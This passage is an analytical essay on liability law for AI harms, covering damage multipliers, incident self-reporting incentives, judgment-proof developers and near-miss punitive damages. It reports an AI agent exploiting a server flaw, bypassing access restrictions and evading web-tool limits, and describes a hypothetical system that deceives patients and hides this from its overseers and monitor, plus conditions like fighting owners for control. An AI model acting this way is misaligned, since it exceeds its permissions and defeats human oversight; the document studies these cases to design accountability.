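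In their model the victim receives whatever the injurer pays, and separating the penalty from the award removes part of the difficulty. If the injurer pays $10 million but the victim still receives $1 million and the state keeps the rest, the multiplier attracts no extra suits. A public authority that brought one case over thousands of small losses would also pay for only one set of lawyers.

Publicity from a successful case can lower the right payment per case. In *Publicity and the Optimal Punitive Damage Multiplier*, Yun (2001) imagines ten victims who each lose $1,000. Each has a 10% chance of detecting the harm and then a 50% chance of winning, so the overall chance of a successful claim is 5% and the usual payment would be $20,000 per case. But each victory has a 50% chance of attracting publicity, which gives the remaining victims a 40% chance of detecting the harm. This lowers the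 right payment to about $15,200, and the reduction grows with the number of victims. Yun suggests that it can be better to award more in the first cases than in later ones, since without a premium nobody may sue first.

AI incidents could easily follow this pattern. One well-publicised intrusion by an agent might lead hundreds of companies to search their server logs for the same signs. The first company to prove a case would have had little chance of success, but later ones would know what to look for and whom to sue. A court that kept applying the original multiplier would make the developer pay too much.

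### Choosing a base when nobody can price the harm

A multiplier can only be applied to an estimate of harm, and courts struggle to put a figure on lost privacy or eroded trust. One way round this is to ask whether the law is meant to charge for the conduct or to stop it. Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which applies to an act the law permits as long as the actor pays for the consequences, from a sanction, which applies to an act the law forbids. A factory faces a price, for example, if it may make noise as long as it compensates its neighbours.

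A price should equal the harm, because a higher one discourages useful activity, whereas a sanction should exceed the injurer's gain, so that nobody chooses to commit the act. Cooter gives two reasons why the law does not permit everything at a price. First, someone who wants your golf clubs should have to buy them from you, because finding out what they are worth to you is cheaper through a market than through a court. Second, some losses have no price. For example, parents can make no sense of the idea of a sum that would leave them indifferent to the death of their child.

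An authority can impose a sanction without valuing the harm, which makes sanctions attractive for many AI harms. But it needs a forbidden act that careful developers can be sure of avoiding, and it needs to know the gain from that act. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, a working paper published in a journal the next year, found a serious weakness in relying on the gain. If an act brings someone $1,000 and the court puts the gain at $950, the person keeps $50 by going ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the payment is based on the harm instead, it will usually be well above $1,000 even when the court makes a large error.

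They illustrate this with a million people whose gains and harms both vary evenly between $1 and $100. The court holds people liable when the harm appears to exceed the gain, and everyone knows in advance what errors it will make. If the court can be wrong by up to $1 about each, total welfare is 32% below the best possible level when payments equal the gain, but less than 1% below it when payments equal the harm. Even if the error about harm can reach $25, welfare is only 4% below the best possible level when payments equal the harm.

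The result is weaker for harms that nobody can price, because Polinsky and Shavell assume that the court's errors average out to zero. If courts always value lost trust at zero, a payment equal to the estimated harm is also zero. A sanction can also exceed the estimated gain. American racketeering law, which Polinsky and Shavell cite, allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits of the offence. A payment of twice the estimated gain deters unless the court has missed more than half of the gain or the offender expects to escape the penalty.

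Suppose a developer skips $400,000 of testing and releases a chatbot a month early, which earns it another $3 million. The early release exposes the private conversations of 50,000 users, each of whom would have paid $400 to prevent the exposure, so the harm is $20 million. The developer has a 25% chance of having to pay for the harm, and its annual turnover is $2 billion. The rates in the last two rows are illustrations.

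| Basis of the penalty | Payment | Expected liability | Does the early release still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, multiplied by four | $80 million | $20 million | No |
| Whole gain, multiplied by four | $13.6 million | $3.4 million | It breaks even |
| Testing cost avoided, multiplied by four | $1.6 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| 1% of turnover | $20 million | $5 million | No |
| $100 for each user affected | $5 million | $1.25 million | Yes |

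The avoided cost is the easiest figure to prove, since it may appear in the developer's own budget, but it is likely to be too low. A developer that skips testing usually cares more about avoiding the month's delay than saving the $400,000, and outsiders can't easily estimate what that month was worth.

Turnover is easy to observe but has no fixed relation to the harm. If the developer's turnover were $200 million, the payment would be $2 million, its expected liability would be $500,000, and the early release would be profitable. Becker argues that fines should depend on the harm and the cost of enforcement, never directly on the offender's income. Bentham, whom Becker quotes, thought fines should depend on the offender's wealth. One can defend turnover as a rough proxy for the number of people a developer's products reach, but a company with very high revenue can still have a minor incident.

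If a statute sets a fixed amount per violation, the court doesn't have to price any harm, but the total penalty depends on what the law counts as a violation. At $100 per violation, a developer whose release affects 50,000 users pays $5 million if each user counts and $100 if the release counts once. Counting each user gives the developer a reason to affect fewer people, but not to make each exposure less severe, because the amount is the same for a mild exposure and a devastating one.

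Cooter proposes valuing a harm that nobody can price by starting from the care people already think should be taken to prevent it. If the accepted standard requires someone to spend $100 to lower the chance of a child's death by 0.0001, the payment for a death should be $100 divided by 0.0001, or $1 million. That sum gives a self-interested person just enough reason to meet the standard. On this view, juries are better at judging what someone should have done than what a life is worth.

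If accepted practice required a developer to spend $200,000 on tests that cut the chance of exposing users' conversations by two percentage points, the payment would be $10 million ($200,000 divided by 0.02). If the chance of detection were 25%, the payment would rise to $40 million. The method needs an accepted practice, which frontier AI mostly lacks, so people would have to argue about how much testing is enough instead of what privacy is worth. I think most regulators would prefer to argue about testing, since engineers can at least measure how much a test lowers a failure rate.

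### Estimating detection probability for AI harms

To use a multiplier, an authority has to estimate how often developers escape liability. Suppose an AI agent breaks into companies' servers, and 40% of victims notice, 25% of those can identify the developer, half of those bring a case, and half of those win. The detection probability is then 2.5% and the multiplier is 40, well beyond the ratios that American courts usually tolerate for punitive damages. If better logs let half of the victims who notice an intrusion identify the developer, the multiplier falls to 20. When the detection probability is this low, small errors in estimating it change the multiplier substantially, since 2% implies a multiplier of 50 and 3% implies 33.

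The second step, attribution, requires both the developer and the victim to keep records long enough to compare them. Linking an intrusion to a particular model requires something like an identifier that the agent presents to the systems it visits, or a developer's transcript that matches the time and target of the intrusion.

Counting the harms that nobody reported is harder. A developer can search its own records, as Anthropic did with its transcripts. Comparing the incidents it finds with those that victims had already reported would give a detection rate for its own systems. This would provide little information about models that people download and run on their own computers, where the developer has no transcripts.

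Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of the total. Suppose victims report 60 intrusions, a search of developers' logs finds 100, and 12 appear on both lists. The victims reported 12% of the intrusions in the logs. If they reported the same share of all intrusions, there were about 500. The method works only if intrusions on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. Large intrusions probably turn up on both, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated detection probability too high.

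A regulator could test detection directly by staging harmless intrusions at companies that have agreed to take part, without telling their security staff when to expect them. This would measure how many companies notice the intrusion and how many correctly identify its source. It would not measure how many would sue, and companies that volunteer are probably more alert than others.

Knowing the average chance of paying would still not be enough to set a single multiplier, because the right multiplier depends on how that chance changes with the developer's care. Craswell adds that a firm responds to the chance it believes it faces, even if that belief is wrong. A developer that has searched its own logs knows of incidents that nobody outside has noticed. A regulator that worked only from public reports would overestimate the chance of detection, so the developer would expect to pay less than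 the regulator intended.

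## Do larger penalties lead companies to hide incidents?

A damage multiplier makes up for harms that go undetected, but a frontier developer controls much of the detection. It decides which of its agents' actions to record, how long to keep the transcripts, how often to search them and whom to tell. Anthropic found its January 2026 intrusion only because staff were gathering transcripts for METR. A company that kept fewer transcripts, or shared none, might never have discovered the intrusion.

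### Paying to avoid detection

Becker, and later Polinsky and Che, concluded that the penalty should be as large as possible. Arun Malik showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) that this need not hold when offenders can spend money to lower their chance of detection, because a larger fine gives them more reason to do so.

Suppose an agent has done $1 million of damage and outsiders have a 10% chance of tracing it. Deleting transcripts after a week would cut that chance to 5%, but it would cost the developer $200,000 because engineers use the transcripts to fix faults. If the payment is $1 million, deletion saves only $50,000 in expected liability, so the developer keeps the transcripts. If a court applies the usual multiplier of ten, the payment rises to $10 million and deletion saves $500,000, so the developer deletes them. The incident then costs the developer an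 expected $700,000 instead of the intended $1 million, and $200,000 of that is waste. Doubling the payment to $20 million would restore the expected liability, but it would also double the savings from any further concealment.

A separate fine for failing to keep transcripts makes it riskier for a company to hide an incident by deleting them. An inspector can catch the deletion without knowing of any incident, so the chance of being caught can be much higher than 5%.

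### Rewarding a report

The law can also encourage companies to report incidents by setting a lower penalty for those that do. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that examines people at random with probability *p*. Offenders pay *s* if they are caught and *r* if they report first. An offender reports if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*, so the authority should set *r* at that amount or slightly below it. With a 10% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, a developer that reports might pay $950,000. Its incentive to prevent the incident barely changes, since it expects to pay about $1 million whether or not it reports.

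Self-reporting saves a regulator money because it no longer has to audit the companies that have confessed. Suppose 30 of 100 companies have had an incident, and the regulator audits one company in ten at $50,000 each. If those 30 report themselves, it audits only a tenth of the other 70, and its costs fall from $500,000 to $350,000. A company that dislikes risk also gains, because it swaps a small chance of a ruinous penalty for a certain but smaller one. Kaplow and Shavell add that the argument applies to accidents, such as a discharge of pollutants that a firm had tried to prevent.

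The condition is hard to meet when detection is rare. A developer that has read its own logs and puts the chance of detection at 2% expects silence to cost it $200,000, so it will not pay $950,000 to confess. A report also has consequences beyond the regulator's bill, because victims can sue and customers may leave. If *E* is the cost of the incident becoming known, the developer reports only if

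*r* + *E* < *p* × (*s* + *E*)

Suppose *E* is $1 million and the regulator charges a reporter nothing. The penalty for silence still has to exceed $1 million if the chance of detection is 50%, $9 million if it is 10%, and $49 million if it is 2%. (These figures are somewhat too high if the public punishes a cover-up more severely than the incident itself.)

Decoupled liability makes it easier to encourage reporting because a regulator can waive the penalty in return for a report while the victim keeps the right to compensation. Under coupled liability, any discount for the developer reduces the victim's award.

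### When looking for harm raises liability

Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes that offenders know what they did, but a developer knows what its AI agents did only if it looks. Thorough records are also evidence against the developer, which gives it a reason not to look. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, made the same point about companies that are liable for their employees' crimes however hard they tried to prevent them.

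Suppose a developer's agents cause ten incidents a year, each doing $100,000 of harm. Outsiders trace only 5% of them, so the payment is set at $2 million per traced incident to make the expected annual bill equal the total harm of $1 million. A monitoring system would halve the number of incidents, but its records would raise the chance of tracing each one to 40%. At the same payment per traced incident, the developer's expected bill would rise to $4 million even though it caused half as much harm.

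*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) proposes high default penalties, with reductions for firms that monitor, investigate and report. A firm that does all three still owes the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the example, a developer that monitors its agents and reports all five remaining incidents would pay $100,000 for each, or $500,000. Monitoring now saves it $500,000, equal to the harm prevented. A developer that doesn't monitor would still face $2 million per traced incident. One that finds an incident and hides it should face more, perhaps $3 million, because a 5% chance of paying $2 million has an expected cost of $100,000, the same as reporting.

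Arlen and Kraakman keep some liability for firms that meet their duties, because those firms would otherwise ignore the harm they still cause. Without that liability, an AI developer would release too many agents, even if it monitored each one properly.

They wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, although they say the same structure suits accidents governed by strict liability. Part of their reasoning does not apply to AI. Reporting deters employees because prosecutors can then punish them, but an AI agent cannot be imprisoned. For AI, the benefit of investigating is that the developer can correct the model or the test and victims can learn what happened to them.

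A penalty discount has to be large to encourage companies to report incidents. American sentencing guidelines have offered companies lower fines for compliance programmes, reporting and cooperation since 1991. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the reductions are too small to make reporting worthwhile, above all for large firms whose managers took part in the crime. Crimes at publicly held companies lasted about as long after the guidelines as before, which fits Arlen's argument but could have other causes. In 1999 the Justice Department began encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that behaved well, a much bigger reward than a lower fine.

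A small penalty discount for self-reporting may deter crime less than no discount. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* describes a model in which deterrence falls and then rises as leniency increases. A likely reason is that a small discount reduces what executives lose through their shares without persuading the company to report, whereas a large one leads to reports that expose the executives personally.

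### Two reporting programmes

The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a programme of this kind, the Audit Policy, since 1995. A company that finds a violation, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the penalty, though the agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that had used the policy with facilities that had not. Facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced enforcement measures, which gave them reason to think the agency might find out anyway, and if the law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed.

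*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same two researchers, found that facilities that reported and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted attention away from them, much as Kaplow and Shavell recommend. But the companies chose whether to report, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who already meant to do better.

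The Justice Department's leniency programme for cartels, which it expanded in 1993, gives the first member to confess full immunity from criminal charges. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested the programme's effect indirectly. If leniency exposes existing cartels and discourages new ones, discoveries should jump and then fall below their old level. American cases from 1985 to 2005 followed this pattern, and Miller estimated that detection rose by roughly 60% and the formation of new cartels fell by about as much. The estimate relies on a single policy change, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison between similar groups.

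Cartel members race to confess because another member could confess first. A developer that finds a troubling transcript in its own files has no rival that could report it first. Confessing also exposes a cartel member to lawsuits, in which victims can normally claim three times their loss. Congress reduced that exposure in 2004, and a successful leniency applicant that cooperates with the victims now owes only the actual loss from its own sales.

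### The October 2026 disclosures

Anthropic's report of October 9, which covered the false tip in Philadelphia, described four kinds of unintended action on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic had notified each government agency involved but did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

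Some details came from the government instead. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official as saying that a test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department about them on October 8, more than four months after the first application.

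On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned against delayed notification but named no penalty. It called notification "not optional" for any AI company and said it expected Anthropic to help the affected organisations and anyone harmed. At its first official meeting six days later, the force discussed no new laws or rules, although one of its leaders is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

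This response was a poor way to encourage reports. Anthropic received a public rebuke for "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, while a company that had found similar incidents and said nothing would have received only a general warning. Anthropic reported anyway, but other companies could see that its report had led to the rebuke.

### Are the penalties for silence large enough?

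Three sets of rules create specific reporting duties. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act was signed that December and is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it explains how developers can meet a binding duty in the AI Act.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
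| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU code and AI Act | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Most of the known incidents fall outside these rules. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and models that deceive their own developer in ways that make catastrophe materially more likely. The visa applications and the false tip are almost certainly too minor to fall into any of these categories, so there was no penalty for hiding them.

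The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic took nine or ten days to tell the Philadelphia police, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's if the laws had applied. The ten weeks before anyone looked would not have counted under either law. A developer can therefore avoid missing a deadline by never searching its logs, which is the problem Arlen described.

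Kaplow and Shavell's condition gives a rough test for incidents the laws do cover. Suppose a developer that reports an incident pays the state nothing, while one that stays silent risks California's maximum fine of $1 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, reporting is worthwhile only when the cost of the incident becoming known is below about $111,000. If the chance is 2%, the limit is about $20,000. Any incident serious enough to meet California's definition would cost far more than either amount in lawsuits and lost business, so the fine alone will rarely persuade a developer to report one. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, which lowers the cost of reporting but also means that a victim may never hear of the incident.

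The EU's maximum fine is much larger. A developer with $10 billion in turnover risks up to $300 million. That is enough to outweigh the benefit of hiding an incident that carries about $33 million in liability if the chance of detection is 10%, or about $6 million if it is 2%. Actual fines may be well below the maximum, and a serious incident could easily create more than $33 million in liability.

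In the United States, it is unclear how much liability a developer would expose itself to by reporting an incident. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, and quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could commit what would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". If Weil is right, developers risk less by reporting such an act, but victims who learn of it are also less likely to be compensated. Clearer liability would help victims, but it would also give developers more reason to hide incidents, so the penalty for not reporting would need to be larger.

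### Detection from outside and inside

Raising the chance of detection is often better than raising the fine, and governments have started to push for better detection. *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026) describes a closed-door meeting in Singapore in October at which several governments asked Anthropic and OpenAI for quicker reports. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey that would set up a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies. Such a board could find incidents that a developer had missed or chosen not to disclose.

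Employees are closer to the evidence than outsiders are. If 30 people know about an incident and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the authorities, there is about a 45% chance that at least one will. With a 45% chance of being reported, California's $1 million fine outweighs an exposure of up to roughly $830,000, compared with $20,000 when only outsiders can find out.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team who finds a worrying transcript has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law. Weil fears that an AI agent's act may break no law, in which case the engineer would have little protection. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general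 whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them up to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Decoupled liability could fund such a reward from the difference between what the developer pays and what the victim receives. But 30% of the maximum fine under SB 53 is $300,000, and an employee of a frontier developer may hold shares worth many times that, which would lose value if the report seriously damaged the company.

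## What if the harm exceeds everything the developer owns?

A developer with $5 billion in assets that causes $200 billion of damage loses $5 billion. It would lose the same $5 billion if the damage were $1 trillion, or if a court multiplied the damages by ten. Shavell analysed such companies in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and found that they take too little care because they don't bear losses above their assets. They also have little reason to buy insurance, since the cover would mostly protect their victims.

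In an example from Ramakrishnan (2026), *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a developer can cut the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1% by spending $10 million on safety, to 0.5% with $50 million, or to 0.1% with $200 million. The table shows the totals under strict liability.

| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Spending plus expected harm to everyone | Spending plus the developer's own expected loss |
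|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer does best by spending $10 million, even though spending $200 million would be best for society. The extra $190 million would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $45 million.

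Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule does better near insolvency. Under strict liability, a catastrophe ruins the developer however careful it was, whereas under negligence, extra care might persuade a jury to clear it. The company's lawyers can therefore tell its leaders that better testing protects them from ruin. The figures support this argument for the $50 million programme but not for the $200 million one. If the law clearly required the $50 million programme, the developer would adopt it, because it would otherwise expect to lose $60 million. If the law required the $200 million programme, the developer would spend $10 million and accept the risk of liability. To get the developer to spend $200 million, the law has to charge it for the risk while it can still pay.

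### Weil's near-miss damages

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes collecting the money after a near miss, when an AI system has done limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. Weil imagines a system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each.

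Ordinary damages would be $10 million. But suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so the jury orders $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. The general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages is

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

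*N* is the harm expected, at deployment, from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected the system to cause. *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

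The last fraction gives a larger share of the money to victims whose injuries are more revealing. Suppose the same system also sends wrong invoices to 100 hospitals, which lose $100,000 each, and that *E*ₚ is 1 for the deceived participants and 0.2 for the hospitals. *C*ₜ is now $20 million and *E*ₐ is 0.6. Each participant receives about $16.7 million in punitive damages and each hospital about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion because the developer created the same catastrophic risk.

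Estimating *C*ₜ from the harm the system has actually done, as Weil suggests, can set punitive damages too low. If the drug trial had only a 10% chance of injuring anyone, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, and the formula gives total punitive damages of $20 billion. The developer's expected payment was then 10% of that, or $2 billion, as intended. Weil's estimate would keep the total at $2 billion, so the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created.

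To use the formula, a court must also decide which harms are too large for anyone to pay for. Weil told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, although his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that proved it could insure more.

### Who should receive the money?

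An injured participant receives $20 million for a $100,000 loss because the total award depends on the catastrophic risk. The loss determines only how the plaintiffs divide that total. If the same system had injured ten people instead of 100, each would receive $200 million for the same injury.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. This would bring back the settlement problem in Polinsky and Che's model. If a participant would keep only $100,000 and the developer would pay $20.1 million at trial, a private settlement of $1 million makes both better off. The fund would then get nothing, and the public might never learn how the system behaved. To prevent this, a court would have to approve every settlement, or a public authority would have to bring the claim for punitive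 damages.

### Rare or hidden near misses

A developer that expects no near misses does not expect to pay near-miss damages, so, as Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability*, the proposal fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. Weil responds that the law depends more on developers expecting near misses than on actual near-miss cases. If developers think a near miss is likely and take enough care to avoid one, the law can work without anybody paying damages.

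Near misses don't have to be very rare for the proposal to run into trouble, though, because the payment for each has to rise as they become less likely, and a developer can't pay more than it owns. A developer with $5 billion can be charged an expected $2 billion only if the chance of a near miss is at least 40%. Today's largest developers could pay much more than $5 billion, but the risks may be larger too. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, at the $10 million or so per life that American regulators use, comes to about $80 billion. Current tort law would produce a far lower figure, because wrongful-death suits in almost every state leave out what life was worth to the person who died. Weil points out that, read literally, this rule would put the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, and wants states to change it.

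Developers might also eliminate the small incidents and leave the large risk alone. The formula partly removes this incentive. If a developer halves its small harms without reducing the catastrophic risk, *C*ₜ halves and the punitive damages on each remaining dollar of harm double, so its expected punitive damages stay the same. But a developer that eliminates or hides every small harm pays no punitive damages. Weil told Filan that this was a real worry. Adding $2 billion to the cost of an incident also gives developers far more reason to hide it or avoid looking for it. Ramakrishnan considers this the deepest problem with relying on lawsuits, because the public depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models.

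### Juries and tiny probabilities

Experts disagree enormously about catastrophic risk. In the drug-trial example, an expert who put the chance at 0.02% would argue for $200 million, and one who put it at 2% would argue for $20 billion. Weil replies that any programme to reduce AI risk, including regulation, rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after the system has failed in a particular way, so it has information that a regulator writing rules in advance lacks. Weil also told Filan that even wildly inaccurate juries are acceptable as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because a developer responds to the payment it expects on average.

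That second reply is weaker when the developer's assets limit what it can pay. Suppose nine juries in ten would order $200 million and the tenth would order $18.2 billion. The average award is $2 billion, but a developer with $5 billion expects to pay only $680 million, because it can pay no more than $5 billion of the largest award. Erratic juries therefore deter too little even if their awards are right on average.

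The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a formula that leaves juries less to decide. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, a post about the fear that an AI system might improve itself very rapidly and escape control, the damages are

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ⁿ

In Hanson's formula, *H* is the victims' harm, legislators choose *M* and *F*, and *n* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, and stole property, and that its owners monitored it negligently. Hanson would apply strict liability and require insurance.

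If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3, and the jury finds that four conditions were met in the drug trial, the developer owes $20 million × 81, or $1.62 billion. With three conditions it owes $540 million, so the parties would fight over each condition instead of over a probability. Weil objects that the formula gives every condition the same weight and that many of them are matters of degree. The formula also penalizes trivial incidents too heavily. If a court decided that the false tip in Philadelphia involved an agent and intentional deception, the developer would owe $90 million, though a smaller *M* would reduce that amount. Hanson later added that most of the money should go to a much broader group than the victims.

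### Is there legal authority for it?

American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they order punitive damages, and they resist awards many times larger than the compensation. The drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation, and the developer may have been only careless. Weil argues that neither limit fits the purpose of punitive damages, which is to make up for cases where compensation deters too little. Weil also argues that state courts have the power to drop the malice requirement, but doesn't expect them to do so. In the interview with Filan, Weil said that legislation was the more likely route and might also satisfy constitutional due process by giving developers clear notice, but that legislatures almost never make suing easier.

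Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the change would be worth making. Trout argues that near misses that correlate with catastrophe may be hard to find, that juries will improvise their estimates, and that the signal to developers will be so noisy that they may prefer to spend money on lawyers. Trout also calls the proposal unprecedented, and no court seems to have based punitive damages on a catastrophe that did not happen. But as Weil points out to Filan, criminal law does something similar when it punishes attempted murder more severely than an assault that does the same injury.

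### Should lawsuits lead or fill gaps?

Weil's proposal belongs to a broader argument that liability should be the main way of governing frontier AI. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had argued for a smaller role, in which lawsuits fill gaps until regulation arrives and support it afterwards. Their reasons include that a company can pay only what it has, that it is hard to prove a particular model caused a harm, that cases take years, and that harms such as election interference give nobody a clear claim. They also fear a version of the winner's curse, in which the companies that build most eagerly are those that most underestimate the danger.

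Weil replies that regulators can only require precautions that somebody has already thought of. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable system safe, so Weil argues that the law should reward developers for finding out how. Only strict liability does this, because negligence requires only established practice. Weil concedes that harms like election interference need other tools. To counter developers' overconfidence, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, since an insurer would also have to judge a model safe enough.

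Weil holds that a developer isn't liable for negligence if it took every known precaution and released a dangerous model anyway. Ramakrishnan, in a later reply, thinks a court could treat the release itself as negligent. Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would discourage useful releases, because developers would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit. Weil would subsidize those benefits, but a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a particular capability that is usually harmless.

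Ramakrishnan's answers are persuasive for precautions people already understand. A regulator that knows about the $200 million safety programme can require it, and the fine for skipping it need not approach the size of the catastrophe. Spending $10 million instead saves the developer $145 million after counting its own expected loss. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a fine of just over $290 million is enough to make skipping the programme unprofitable, and a developer with $5 billion can pay that. For precautions nobody has invented yet, Weil has the better argument, provided near misses are common enough for the payments to be collectable.

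### Charging in advance

Trout would charge developers for catastrophic risk without waiting for a near miss. A developer that trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the liability for disasters. If the fee equalled the expected harm in Ramakrishnan's example, a developer would pay $2 billion if it spent $10 million on safety and $200 million if it spent $200 million, so it would choose the larger safety budget.

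An agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of experts put a risk at one in a thousand and the group had expected only 15% to do so, that answer scores well. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, so an honest answer usually has the best chance of being surprisingly common. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Each developer would then have a reason to report the risks that raise its rivals' fees. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

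Part of the fee income would fund safety research. Trout recommends a matching formula under which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, but if one developer gave $4 million, it would receive $4 million. The formula favours research that many developers want.

Setting the fee is the hard part. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators paid for government cover because they depended on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout's own fee would depend on computing power and would have the same fault unless the survey produced a separate estimate for each developer. Weil doubts that anyone can measure a system's risk well enough beforehand to tax it. A fee can at least be collected however rare near misses are, and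 it completely separates the penalty from the award because the developer pays before there is any victim. The state would compensate the victims of a disaster, though Trout notes that after an extinction governments would be judgment-proof too.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that schemes like this can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits, and a fee set too low would have that effect.

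A developer could instead post a bond, depositing, say, $5 billion before releasing a model and losing it only after a specified incident. This guarantees that the money exists, but the developer still has no financial reason to worry about harm above $5 billion. The deposit would also cost the developer $400 million a year if the capital could earn 8% elsewhere.

Compulsory insurance puts more money at stake for the same outlay. If the premium equals the expected claim and the insurer can see how careful the developer is, $10 billion of cover would move the developer in Ramakrishnan's example from the $10 million programme to the $50 million one. It would choose the $200 million programme once its cover and its own assets together exceeded $37.5 billion, which is less than a fifth of the possible harm. *Foom liability*, a post that builds on Hanson's proposal, suggests cover on this scale,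 with the most ambitious laboratories insuring against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers that face such losses to act almost as regulators, by modelling the risks and attending to safe design. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more doubtful, because insurers usually cap what they will pay and some researchers think insurers' influence on their customers is overstated.

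### What insurers will cover in 2026

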